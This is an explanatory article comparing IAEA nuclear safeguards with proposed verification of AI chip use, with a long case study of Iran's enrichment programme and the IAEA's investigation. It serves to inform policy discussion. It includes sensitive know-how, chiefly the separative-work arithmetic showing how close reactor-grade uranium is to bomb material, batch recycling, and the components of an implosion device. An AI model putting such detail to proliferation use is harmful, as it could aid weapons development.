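# Telling weapons use from civilian use in nuclear materials and in AI computing

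## Nuclear safeguards, AI chips and the question of what they are used for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, which consist of accounting, inspection and surveillance, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both pointed to the agency as a model for governing artificial intelligence, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). In most versions of the idea, inspectors would check what the owners of large data centres do with their chips. A common objection is that a nuclear weapons programme needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, both of which an inspector can measure, whereas an AI chip multiplies numbers in much the same way whether the result is a tutoring program or a targeting system.

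### Uranium and plutonium

A material is fissile if a slow neutron can split its nuclei and the splitting frees enough new neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. A reactor holds that reaction at a steady rate, while in a bomb it grows uncontrolled within about a microsecond. The two most important fissile materials are uranium-235, which occurs in nature heavily diluted, and plutonium-239, which hardly occurs in nature.

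Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, which is about 0.7% when mined. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically, so a plant has to separate the two by weight. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in fast rotors called centrifuges. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the slightly enriched gas nearer the axis goes on to the next machine. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so plants link hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade. The final share of uranium-235, called the enrichment level, is 3–5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. The same centrifuges can produce either, but an inspector can measure the level in a sample. This makes the enrichment level a marker, a measurable property that serves as evidence of what something is for.

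Every ordinary power reactor makes some plutonium, because uranium-238 in the fuel captures a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. The plutonium stays inside the used fuel, which is too radioactive to handle without heavy shielding. To extract it, a reprocessing plant chops up the fuel, dissolves it in nitric acid and draws off the uranium and plutonium with a solvent. The separated plutonium can go into fresh reactor fuel or into a bomb.

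### The treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency safeguards only particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five weapon states, under voluntary offers. A party can also leave the treaty, and Iran was considering doing so in October 2026, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026).

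The template for the treaty's safeguards agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 gives the aim as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to weapons or other nuclear explosives, "or for purposes unknown", and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". In a 1980 survey of its methods, the IAEA quantified "significant quantities" and "timely". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone could make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. Timeliness depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, which the agency's advisers estimated at seven to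 ten days for plutonium metal and about a year for low-enriched uranium.

The basic method is bookkeeping. A plant's operator records how much nuclear material was there at the start of a period, adds what came in and subtracts what went out to get the "book inventory". Inspectors then check a physical count against it, and the difference is the "material unaccounted for". This difference is almost never zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error.

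The larger that error, the harder it is to detect a real loss without raising more false alarms. Suppose a plant's books call for 520 kilograms of plutonium and the count finds 517. If the standard error of the whole balance is 2 kilograms, a gap of 3 kilograms is unremarkable. The agency might set its alarm at 3.3 kilograms, which gives a false-alarm rate (the share of honest balances that the test wrongly flags) of 5%. A real loss of 8 kilograms would then trip the alarm about 99 times in 100. If the standard error doubles to 4 kilograms and the false-alarm rate stays the same, the chance of detecting that loss falls to about 64%. In 1980 the agency usually aimed for a 90 or 95% chance of detection. Where measurement alone falls short of that, it relies on seals and cameras.

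All of this takes away some of the operator's privacy, and INFCIRC/153 is meant to limit that loss. Under paragraph 8, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises for inspectors to examine there.

### Why "purposes unknown" matters

Because of those two words, inspectors do not have to prove what missing plutonium is for. The IAEA's 1980 survey states that the agency need not determine the use of diverted material or show that it went into a weapon. Unexplained missing material counts against a state even if nobody has found a bomb programme.

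Under paragraph 19, if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", its Board of Governors may report the state to the UN Security Council. This shifts much of the burden of proof to the state, though the Board must first give it every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance.

The shift is only partial. Carlson (2022) writes in *IAEA safeguards* that the phrase exists because inspectors are unlikely ever to find a weapon, so requiring irrefutable proof would defeat the system. But Carlson adds that the Board cannot infer diversion just because a purpose is unknown. It needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not, and it must investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers. Carlson counts six states that the agency had reported for non-compliance by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

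### What an AI chip does

An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a similar processor, performs a huge number of multiplications and additions in parallel. This suits neural networks, which consist mostly of numbers, called parameters, that the chip multiplies with input data. A large language model has billions of parameters or more.

Training is computation that changes the parameters. It proceeds in steps, and a step has three phases:

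- In the forward pass the chips run a batch of text through the network, layer by layer, and produce a prediction of the next word or word fragment (a "token") at every position. A formula then scores how far the predictions were from the real text. The score is the loss.
- In the backward pass the chips work from the loss back through the layers and calculate, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. These values together are the gradient.
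- In the parameter update every parameter moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L, where θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the gradient and η for a small step size.

A large training run repeats this for many thousands of batches across thousands of chips. The chips generally have to pool their gradients before each update, so the network between them carries heavy traffic.

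Inference means running the finished model, which needs only the forward pass. A chatbot predicts one token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete, without changing the model's parameters.

The usual measure for both is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about 4 more. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes around 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, the training takes about 3.3 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), or about two weeks on 10,000 chips.

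The same 10,000 chips could spend the same two weeks on inference, processing about 30 trillion tokens for customers with an identical FLOP total. The total alone therefore cannot distinguish training from inference. But training's backward pass and pooling of gradients leave traces in power draw and network traffic, and researchers have begun to measure how reliable those traces are.

### What, how much, and what for

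An outside inspector, or verifier, may want to know what activity is going on at a nuclear plant or data centre, how much of it there is, and what it is for. People who argue about AI verification often don't distinguish between these three questions.

A verifier checking activity might ask whether an enrichment plant is producing uranium enriched to 4% or 60%, or whether a data centre's chips are training a model, serving one to customers or simulating the weather. A verifier who knows the activity may still not know the quantity. They could be quite sure that a plant reprocesses fuel without knowing whether 8 kilograms of plutonium have left the building, or know that a company is training a model without knowing whether the run used the declared 10²⁵ FLOP or ten times that. The purpose may also be unclear. A store of separated plutonium may be meant for a reactor or a warhead, and a company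 that trains a strong coding model may mean to sell it to banks, a military cyber unit or both.

Safeguards inspectors answer the first two questions by measurement and avoid much of the third through the category "purposes unknown". That works because the state has declared its material and must account for it, so a gap is suspicious whatever the reason for it. A similar rule could apply to computing: operators would declare how they use their chip-hours, and unexplained chip-hours would count against them. However, an inspector can come back and reweigh plutonium, which lasts for thousands of years, while someone verifying past computing depends on whatever record someone kept of it.

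### The dispute over the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear experience, and finds that verification is a dominant theme in those about international institutions and agreements. Three works together cover most of the subject.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that the sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programmes "has no analogue for AI". A country can run power reactors without reprocessing or enriching uranium to bomb grade, two processes that they say have no peaceful purpose. The United States has based nuclear cooperation with nearly 50 countries on that distinction. Klyman and Piliero see no similarly narrow capability that would separate military from civilian AI. A system that helps chemists synthesise new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin,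 and a tool that drafts business emails can draft disinformation. They accept that both technologies need finite physical inputs and that controls on chips can limit who builds the most advanced models. But once a model exists it is software, and they think preventing its spread or misuse is next to impossible. They would put most of the effort into norms of behaviour, including advance notice of large training runs. The critique in AI Frontiers is more sceptical. It cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China as evidence that AI has no input governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium.

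Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, start from those inputs, comparing uranium's path from ore through enrichment with the path from raw materials to chips and then, through training, to a model. Both paths are long and expensive, and both end in a product with safe and harmful uses. They call the analogy imperfect but encouraging, because governments have tracked nuclear material for decades with records, serial numbers and inspections, and could try the same with chips. They think chips may be easier in one respect, because some steps in chip production depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

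Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with nuclear materials has limits. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it carries out the process rather than being changed by it. Chips emit no radiation for border detectors to pick up. Enriched uranium has far fewer possible uses than a capable model, which is close to Klyman and Piliero's point. If someone publishes a trained model's parameters, others can skip the expensive training step, which has no obvious nuclear parallel. Sastry and colleagues also judge that, with the techniques of 2024, monitoring what chips compute would probably be too intrusive for states to accept from one another.

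Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asks the narrower question of whether states could verify rules on training large models if the chips themselves carried mechanisms that help with verification. Baker expresses "qualified optimism" and expects the main difficulties (secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent) to shrink to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before, provided two conditions are met, which Baker calls "tall orders". Engineers must develop secure and affordable ways to check chips while protecting secrets, and states must set up an early, incomplete system that they can tighten later.

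The nuclear record Baker relies on is mixed. Inspections under agreements based on the 1972 template missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria because the designers of those agreements had concentrated on declared sites. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to ones inspectors visited. The stronger system that followed, which gives inspectors wider access under an "Additional Protocol", has had no known major failure, but Baker says it has hardly faced a serious test. Baker also lists nuclear inspection tools that would not work for AI. For example, centrifuges that make weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can find some distance away, but nothing comparable escapes from a data centre.

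These authors disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they have different rules in mind. If states agreed to limit training runs above a certain size, regardless of who ran them or why, a verifier would need to establish whether training was happening and how large the run was. The lack of a line between civil and military AI would then matter little. If states agreed instead to keep AI out of some military role, the verifier would need to establish what the AI was used for, and Klyman and Piliero's objection would apply in full. Even the first kind of rule would work only if someone outside a data centre could tell training from other work often enough, without learning too much else. Finding out whether they can requires measurements on chips, which none of the three works set out to make.

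## Iran: what the enrichment level shows and what it leaves open

Military and civilian use look easiest to tell apart with enriched uranium, because an inspector can measure how close a batch is to the 90% enrichment typical of bombs. Iran is the hardest test case for this measure. It has enriched uranium under inspection for most of the past two decades and has always denied wanting a bomb. Yet the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) identifies it as the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT to have produced and stockpiled uranium enriched to 60%.

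### How inspectors measure enrichment

For the most accurate measurement, an inspector takes a few grams of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges spin as a gas, and ships it to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna. A mass spectrometer there gives the uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply. Counting the atoms on each path gives the enrichment level to within a fraction of 1% of its value, though the result may take weeks.

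Inspectors can measure enrichment on the spot with a gamma-ray detector. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with a characteristic energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts, and uranium absorbs them within a short distance. A detector held against a full cylinder therefore picks up rays only from the outermost layer of uranium, so the count rate depends on the enrichment level and hardly at all on how much uranium is behind that layer. The error is usually a few per cent, partly because the cylinder's steel wall also absorbs some of the rays. Inspectors can also fix a detector to a pipe to monitor enrichment continuously, as they did at Iran's main plant under the 2015 nuclear agreement.

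Both methods require the inspector to know where the uranium is. Swipe sampling, which the IAEA calls environmental sampling, can detect traces of material that the operator has moved or never declared. Enrichment plants leak tiny amounts of uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture in the air to form solid particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. These settle on floors, pipes and ledges and can stay there for years. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and sends it to a laboratory. The laboratory measures the enrichment of each uranium particle separately, because an average over the whole cloth would hide a few bomb-grade particles among thousands enriched to 4%.

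A particle of enriched uranium is firm evidence that someone enriched uranium to that level, but poor evidence of who did it or how much they made. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which had declared none. Iran said the particles came from imported centrifuge parts that were already contaminated. The IAEA tested parts from Pakistan, the source of Iran's first designs, and concluded in 2005 that the results mostly supported Iran's account. Treating every such particle as proof of bomb-grade production would have raised a false alarm.

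### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to a bomb

Even a perfect measurement describes only the uranium a plant has already made. A centrifuge holds a few grams of gas, which the operator can flush out in under an hour. The operator of a plant built for reactor fuel can then feed its product back in and start making bomb-grade uranium within days, which is called batch recycling. The operator can also re-pipe the machines into a longer, narrower cascade, which takes more time to set up but uses the machines more efficiently. Glaser (2008) simulated such scenarios, including batch recycling, for a typical first-generation centrifuge in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*.

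How long the whole job takes depends on separative work, which measures the effort of splitting one mixture of isotopes into a richer and a poorer one. Physicists define it so that a given centrifuge supplies roughly the same amount each year whatever level it is working at. Suppose F kilograms of feed become P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, called tails, and let f, p and w be the share of uranium-235 in each. The work is then

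ΔU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)].

The function V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The result is in separative work units.

Making 1 kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235), with tails of 0.3%, requires 218.2 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails. These amounts follow because the feed must contain as much uranium-235 as the product and tails combined. The value function V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the separative work is 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193 separative work units.

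If the plant stops first at 4.5%, a normal level for reactor fuel, it needs 23.6 kilograms of that material to make 1 kilogram at 90%. Producing the 23.6 kilograms takes about 147 units, and enriching it to 90% takes another 46. The second step also leaves 22.6 kilograms at the natural level, which can be reused as feed. So about three-quarters of the work of making bomb material is done by the time the uranium reaches the level of reactor fuel. This is because most of the work goes into removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235, but the ratio is already down to 21 at 4.5% and is below 1 at 60%.

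The same calculation for several levels that matter in Iran's case gives:

| Enrichment level reached | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work done | Units of work left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 30.2 | 73% | 52 |
| 4.5% | 23.6 | 76% | 46 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 92% | 16 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 98% | 4 |

A plant's capacity therefore matters as well as its product. Enriching a year's fuel for one large power reactor takes about 120,000 separative work units. The same capacity could turn natural uranium into more than 600 kilograms of 90% uranium a year, about 22 times the IAEA's significant quantity, and it would work faster if it started with enriched reactor fuel. An inspector could visit such a plant every month and correctly find nothing above 5%, even though the plant was within weeks of making material for a bomb.

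### Iran's enrichment from 2002 to 2025

Iran obtained its first centrifuge designs and parts on the black market in 1987 and kept the work secret for 15 years. An exiled opposition group exposed the plant under construction at Natanz in August 2002. Inspectors then visited and found that Iran had also run unreported enrichment experiments. Instruments had not detected this work, which is unsurprising because a centrifuge plant uses about as much power per square metre as a restaurant, and its leaks are too faint to detect more than a few kilometres away. In 2009 Iran disclosed another plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, after Western intelligence agencies had found it.

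Iran began enriching uranium to 20% in 2010, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The reactor does run on 20% fuel, so the explanation was plausible, even though enriching to 20% takes more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%.

In July 2015 Iran and six powers agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which capped enrichment at 3.67% for 15 years. Since enriching uranium to that level already takes 73% of the work of reaching 90%, the negotiators also cut the number of operating centrifuges and limited Iran's stock to about 203 kilograms of uranium. Enriched further, that stock would have yielded about 7 kilograms at 90%, a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity.

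Iran applied the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, from January 2016 until February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025). In 2025 the agency put the cost of its extra work to verify the agreement and the protocol at €10.4 million a year, which is cheap by the standards of arms control.

The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran exceeded the agreement's 3.67% enrichment limit in July 2019, returned to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60% that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. Iranian officials said they wanted the 60% uranium to make medical isotopes. Producers elsewhere have used highly enriched uranium for this, but never more than about 50 kilograms a year worldwide, and Iran went on to accumulate several hundred kilograms. In this case, the quantity was better evidence of purpose than the enrichment level alone.

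The most alarming enrichment reading came in January 2023, when swipe samples from Fordow contained particles enriched to 83.7%. Iran had declared production there at up to 60%. Inspectors had also found that Iran had changed how it connected two cascades at the plant. According to Crisis Group, the IAEA told its members that Iran had made this "substantial change" without informing it in advance. Iran's atomic energy chief called the agency's account incorrect. Iran attributed the particles to unintended fluctuations in the enrichment level while operators were starting production at 60%. Such fluctuations can happen because gas that stays in a cascade longer than planned becomes more enriched. Inspectors found no stock above 60%, and by May 2023 the agency judged Iran's explanation of the particles consistent with its own information and had no further questions.

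In this episode, swipe sampling detected a brief excursion that the operator had not reported, but it could not show whether the excursion was an accident or a trial. The agency settled the matter by checking records and material balances.

In December 2024 Iran changed the feed at Fordow from uranium enriched to up to 5% to uranium enriched to up to 20%. eNCA's *Iran plans to 'significantly increase' enriched uranium production* reported the IAEA's calculation that output of uranium enriched to 60% would rise from 4.7 to more than 34 kilograms a month. The product's enrichment level stayed the same, so a verifier who tracked only that number would have missed the projected sevenfold increase.

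The IAEA estimates that when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Iran held 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 6,024.4 kilograms at up to 5%, 184.1 at up to 20% and 440.9 at up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60% material, and the agency estimated the rest from earlier operating records. If all 440.9 kilograms were at 60%, they contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities. Until the attack, inspectors knew the level and quantity of Iran's most sensitive material to within a few per cent.

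### What inspectors can verify in late 2026

The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites. The IAEA (2025) reported in November that they had returned to many of the undamaged ones. The agency stopped work again after the United States and Israel began a new campaign on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, in June and September. Its working reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, so the station is one of the least worrying nuclear sites in the country.

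In its June 2026 report, the IAEA said it could not verify the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's uranium stock, or whether Iran had stopped enriching. It had not seen the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges since February 2021, so it could not say how many centrifuges Iran has. The agency therefore no longer knows the material available or the capacity to enrich it further, both of which the separative-work calculation requires.

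Inspectors should normally check uranium at this level every month. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reported that in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" for a year and a half. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken chain of seals, camera footage and records that lets an inspector know a cylinder still holds what it held at the last measurement. Once the chain breaks, inspectors have to find and measure everything again.

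Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its 20% and 60% uranium. The agency asked to inspect, and Iran refused. The vehicles might have been removing uranium, clearing rubble or delivering cement, and satellite images can't show the enrichment level of uranium in a closed cylinder.

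Iran also has an enrichment plant that no inspector has ever seen. Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnel network, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Earlier notice could have helped. States are supposed to submit design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility, but Iran stopped applying that rule in 2021. The older version requires notice only about 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

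In June 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026), but by November they still had not. Iran's stated reason is that the United States, as a member of the agency's board, would learn what inspectors found and could use it to choose targets. The four Western powers call this stonewalling. Iran has an obvious interest in making this argument, but a state that has just lost its plants to air strikes has reason to worry about who learns where the surviving material is. The agency's confidentiality rules have to be strong enough to overcome that worry, and so far they have not been.

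### The search for a bomb design

Uranium enriched to 60% is hard to explain as fuel, but a government might make it as a step towards a bomb, to keep that option open, or to trade away in negotiations. The uranium would be the same in each case. In November 2007, the IAEA cited the "dual nature of enrichment technology" as one reason it could not draw a conclusion about the original purpose of parts of Iran's programme.

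To judge purpose, the agency looked for work that a bomb requires and a reactor does not. It concentrated on an implosion device, in which conventional explosives around a uranium core explode at the same instant and squeeze it until a chain reaction starts. Such a device needs very fast detonators, a way to start the explosion evenly over a sphere, and a source of neutrons to begin the reaction. A military would also want a warhead that fits on a missile. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) covers these and other subjects in 12 areas.

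Much of the evidence came from documents. One set, which the agency called the "alleged studies", described work in 2002 and 2003 to fit a spherical payload into Iran's Shahab-3 missile. It also identified workshops that had made model parts. Inspectors visited two of these in October 2015 and found that their features and capabilities matched the descriptions. Other information described the AMAD Plan, an organisation led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh that had run the work until late 2003. Iran denied that such a programme had existed but confirmed much of what the agency knew about the organisations involved.

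Procurement was weaker evidence. Iran had bought equipment through companies with no direct link to its atomic energy organisation or defence ministry, but mainly for its fuel programme, which had trouble buying openly under sanctions. The agency also had signs of attempts to buy items useful in developing a bomb. Iran acknowledged an enquiry about one high-speed camera, but said it had wanted the camera for a conventional purpose and had never bought it.

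The experiments were harder to explain, but many had a possible use outside nuclear weapons. Iran had developed detonators that fire within a microsecond of one another. It said they were meant to prevent accidents with explosives, and it listed five such accidents. The IAEA found that the dates did not fit and that the accidents were unrelated to the detonator work. Iran also said that its oil and gas industry wanted the detonators for cutting equipment in deep boreholes, which the agency accepted as consistent with industry practice. The IAEA concluded that the detonators were relevant to a nuclear bomb, but acknowledged that their civilian and conventional military uses were growing.

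Iran and the agency had a similar exchange over a technique for setting off explosives at many points at once, which Iran said was for conventional munitions. A foreign expert who had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme had been in Iran from 1996 to 2001. Iran confirmed his stay but said he had worked on nanodiamonds. The agency judged the technique relevant to a bomb and to "a small number of alternative applications". Looking for weapons design instead of weapons material left fewer innocent explanations but did not rule them all out.

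The dispute over the Parchin military complex came closest to being tested against physical evidence. Satellite images and other information indicated that in 2000 Iran had installed a large steel cylinder in a building there, apparently to contain explosions of up to 70 kilograms of explosives. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. After the agency asked for access in February 2012, satellite images showed Iran covering the building, replacing walls and part of the roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground. The agency's head entered the building in September 2015 and found that the cylinder was no longer there.

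Samples from the building contained no trace of the explosives or their ingredients that long-term storage would have left, and the IAEA concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account. Rebuilding that could remove traces of a bomb experiment could also remove traces of stored chemicals, which weakens this evidence against Iran's account. The samples did contain two particles of processed natural uranium, which the agency considered too few to indicate a connection with nuclear material.

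The agency's firmest finding was that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. It relied on information from member states and on published Iranian papers that shared some wording and parameters with that information. Iran denied the modelling and attributed the papers to the work of one researcher, whose doctoral thesis it showed to the agency.

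Enrichment measurements contributed almost nothing to the IAEA's findings on Iran's suspected weapons work. According to the agency's information, those involved used substitute materials in some of the work to avoid contaminating their equipment, so swipe samples could not detect uranium from it. The agency's assessment came in December 2015, 12 years after the main programme had apparently stopped. It concluded that the work had not advanced beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of some skills, according to the text in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*. The IAEA had no credible indications of weapons work after 2009, or that Iran had diverted nuclear material for it. Iran sent a formal response the following month, which the IAEA circulated to members in *Communication Dated 7 January 2016 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2016).

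### Evaluating the state as a whole

The IAEA combines different kinds of evidence in what it calls a state evaluation, an approach it adopted after the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991. Analysts first identify how a particular country could obtain material for a bomb, such as by taking it from a declared plant or enriching uranium at a secret one, and what traces each route would leave. They then compare the country's declarations with inspection results, swipe samples, satellite images, trade data, scientific publications and information from other governments, and investigate any inconsistencies.

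The agency concentrated on Iran's highly enriched uranium route to a weapon. It judged its information on the weapons work to be "overall, credible" because a wide variety of independent sources agreed on technical content, people, organisations and dates. This is a reasonable test, but agreement is weaker evidence if some of the sources share an origin, and outsiders cannot check for this when governments supply information in confidence. Iran dismissed the alleged studies as forgeries.

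The agency revised some of its findings. It came to regard one indication of work on neutron sources as weaker than it had thought, and it decided on re-examination that a possible discrepancy of several kilograms of natural uranium in one laboratory's records was within measurement error. Such corrections are a good sign, but they do not show how often the agency is wrong. Inspectors can calculate how often a material balance will raise a false alarm, but they have no comparable set of cases for checking a judgement about a whole country's intentions.

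Swipe samples and documents sometimes support each other. The 2015 assessment placed a 2003 explosives experiment at a location called Marivan, and inspectors found uranium particles there after getting access in 2020. The IAEA also found particles elsewhere, and DW reported that the agency was still waiting for Iran to explain particles from three undeclared locations. In 2023 the IAEA accepted that the Marivan particles might have come from a mine and laboratory that a foreign organisation once ran there, but it did not change its view of the explosives work. Western officials suspected that the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA's Board of Governors Finds Iran Isn't Complying with Nuclear Obligations*.

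In May 2025 the agency concluded that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, using some undeclared material, but it had no credible indications that such a programme was continuing. Iran appears to have been working on a bomb around 2003, when it had hardly any nuclear material. By 2025 it had enough material for about ten bombs, but there were no credible signs of a coordinated effort to build one. A verifier relying only on evidence about design, or only on evidence about enrichment, would have misjudged one of those periods.

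Iran answered the 2025 assessment by restating its rejection of nuclear weapons and its commitment to the NPT. On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. Neither finding specified what the uranium was for. The Board did not have to establish this, because safeguards also cover diversion for "purposes unknown".

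## Plutonium and submarine fuel: materials whose composition does not settle their use

Iran's rising enrichment level was at least a warning, since ordinary power reactors don't need uranium enriched to 60%. Inspectors can infer less from the composition of plutonium. Engineers use it to classify plutonium as "weapon-grade" or "reactor-grade", but both kinds can explode. Conversely, uranium enriched enough for a warhead may be intended as submarine fuel. American and British submarines use uranium at least as enriched as that in warheads, and the NPT lets a state without nuclear weapons use the same fuel.

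### How time in a reactor changes plutonium

When a plutonium-239 nucleus in a reactor absorbs a slow neutron, it has about a three-in-four chance of splitting. Otherwise it becomes plutonium-240, which can absorb more neutrons and turn into still heavier isotopes. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more neutrons its plutonium absorbs, so the share of plutonium-240 grows.

A rough formula shows how fast. Suppose a reactor makes plutonium-239 at a steady rate for a time t. The average nucleus has then been there for half that time, so

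(plutonium-240) / (plutonium-239) ≈ σφt / 2.

Here σ is a nucleus's effective target area for capturing a slow neutron without splitting, about 2.7 × 10⁻²² square centimetres, and φ is the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre per second. If φ is 3 × 10¹³, a plausible value for a power reactor, the ratio is about 1% after one month and 6% after six. For longer stays the formula overestimates the ratio, because the reactor also uses up plutonium-240. Fuel stays in a typical power reactor for three to five years, and by then about 60% of its plutonium is plutonium-239 and 24% is plutonium-240.

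The United States calls plutonium weapon-grade if less than 7% of it is plutonium-240, and reactor-grade if the share is 19% or more. A government that wants weapon-grade plutonium takes the fuel out of the reactor after a few weeks or months, which inspectors may notice. Most power reactors have to shut down to refuel, and doing that every few months would waste fuel and a lot of electricity. Some, including Canada's heavy-water reactors, refuel while running, so removing fuel early is less conspicuous.

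Bomb designers prefer a low share of plutonium-240 because it splits spontaneously, and a kilogram of it gives off about a million neutrons a second. In an implosion bomb, a stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the explosives have finished squeezing the core. The core then blows apart early and releases less energy, which designers call a fizzle. Reactor-grade plutonium emits about six times as many neutrons as weapon-grade and about four times as much heat, and it exposes the people who handle it to more radiation. Everyone agrees that these are problems for a designer, but people disagree about whether they prevent a bomb.

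### Denaturing and the 1962 test

The earliest American plan for international control of atomic energy assumed that a material's composition more or less settled its use. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own the world's dangerous nuclear plants, including enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who headed the committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants who wrote it.

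The Acheson-Lilienthal report said that uranium-235 and plutonium "can be denatured", meaning that the proposed international authority could mix in other isotopes to make them poor explosives but still usable as fuel. Uranium would be mixed with uranium-238, which only an enrichment plant can remove. Plutonium would be mixed with plutonium-240, which is harder to remove because it differs from plutonium-239 by a single unit of mass. Under the plan, countries could then run reactors on denatured fuel without close supervision. Time magazine called the claim the "heart & soul" of the plan, since the authority was to distribute the supposedly harmless materials freely.

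Doubts arose within two weeks of publication. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, gathered its leading scientists to review how much safety denaturing offered, according to a press release in the U.S. Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They concluded that denaturing could make a system of controls more flexible but could not remove the danger by itself. The idea has held up fairly well for uranium, since reactor fuel enriched to 4% is in effect denatured, but less well for plutonium.

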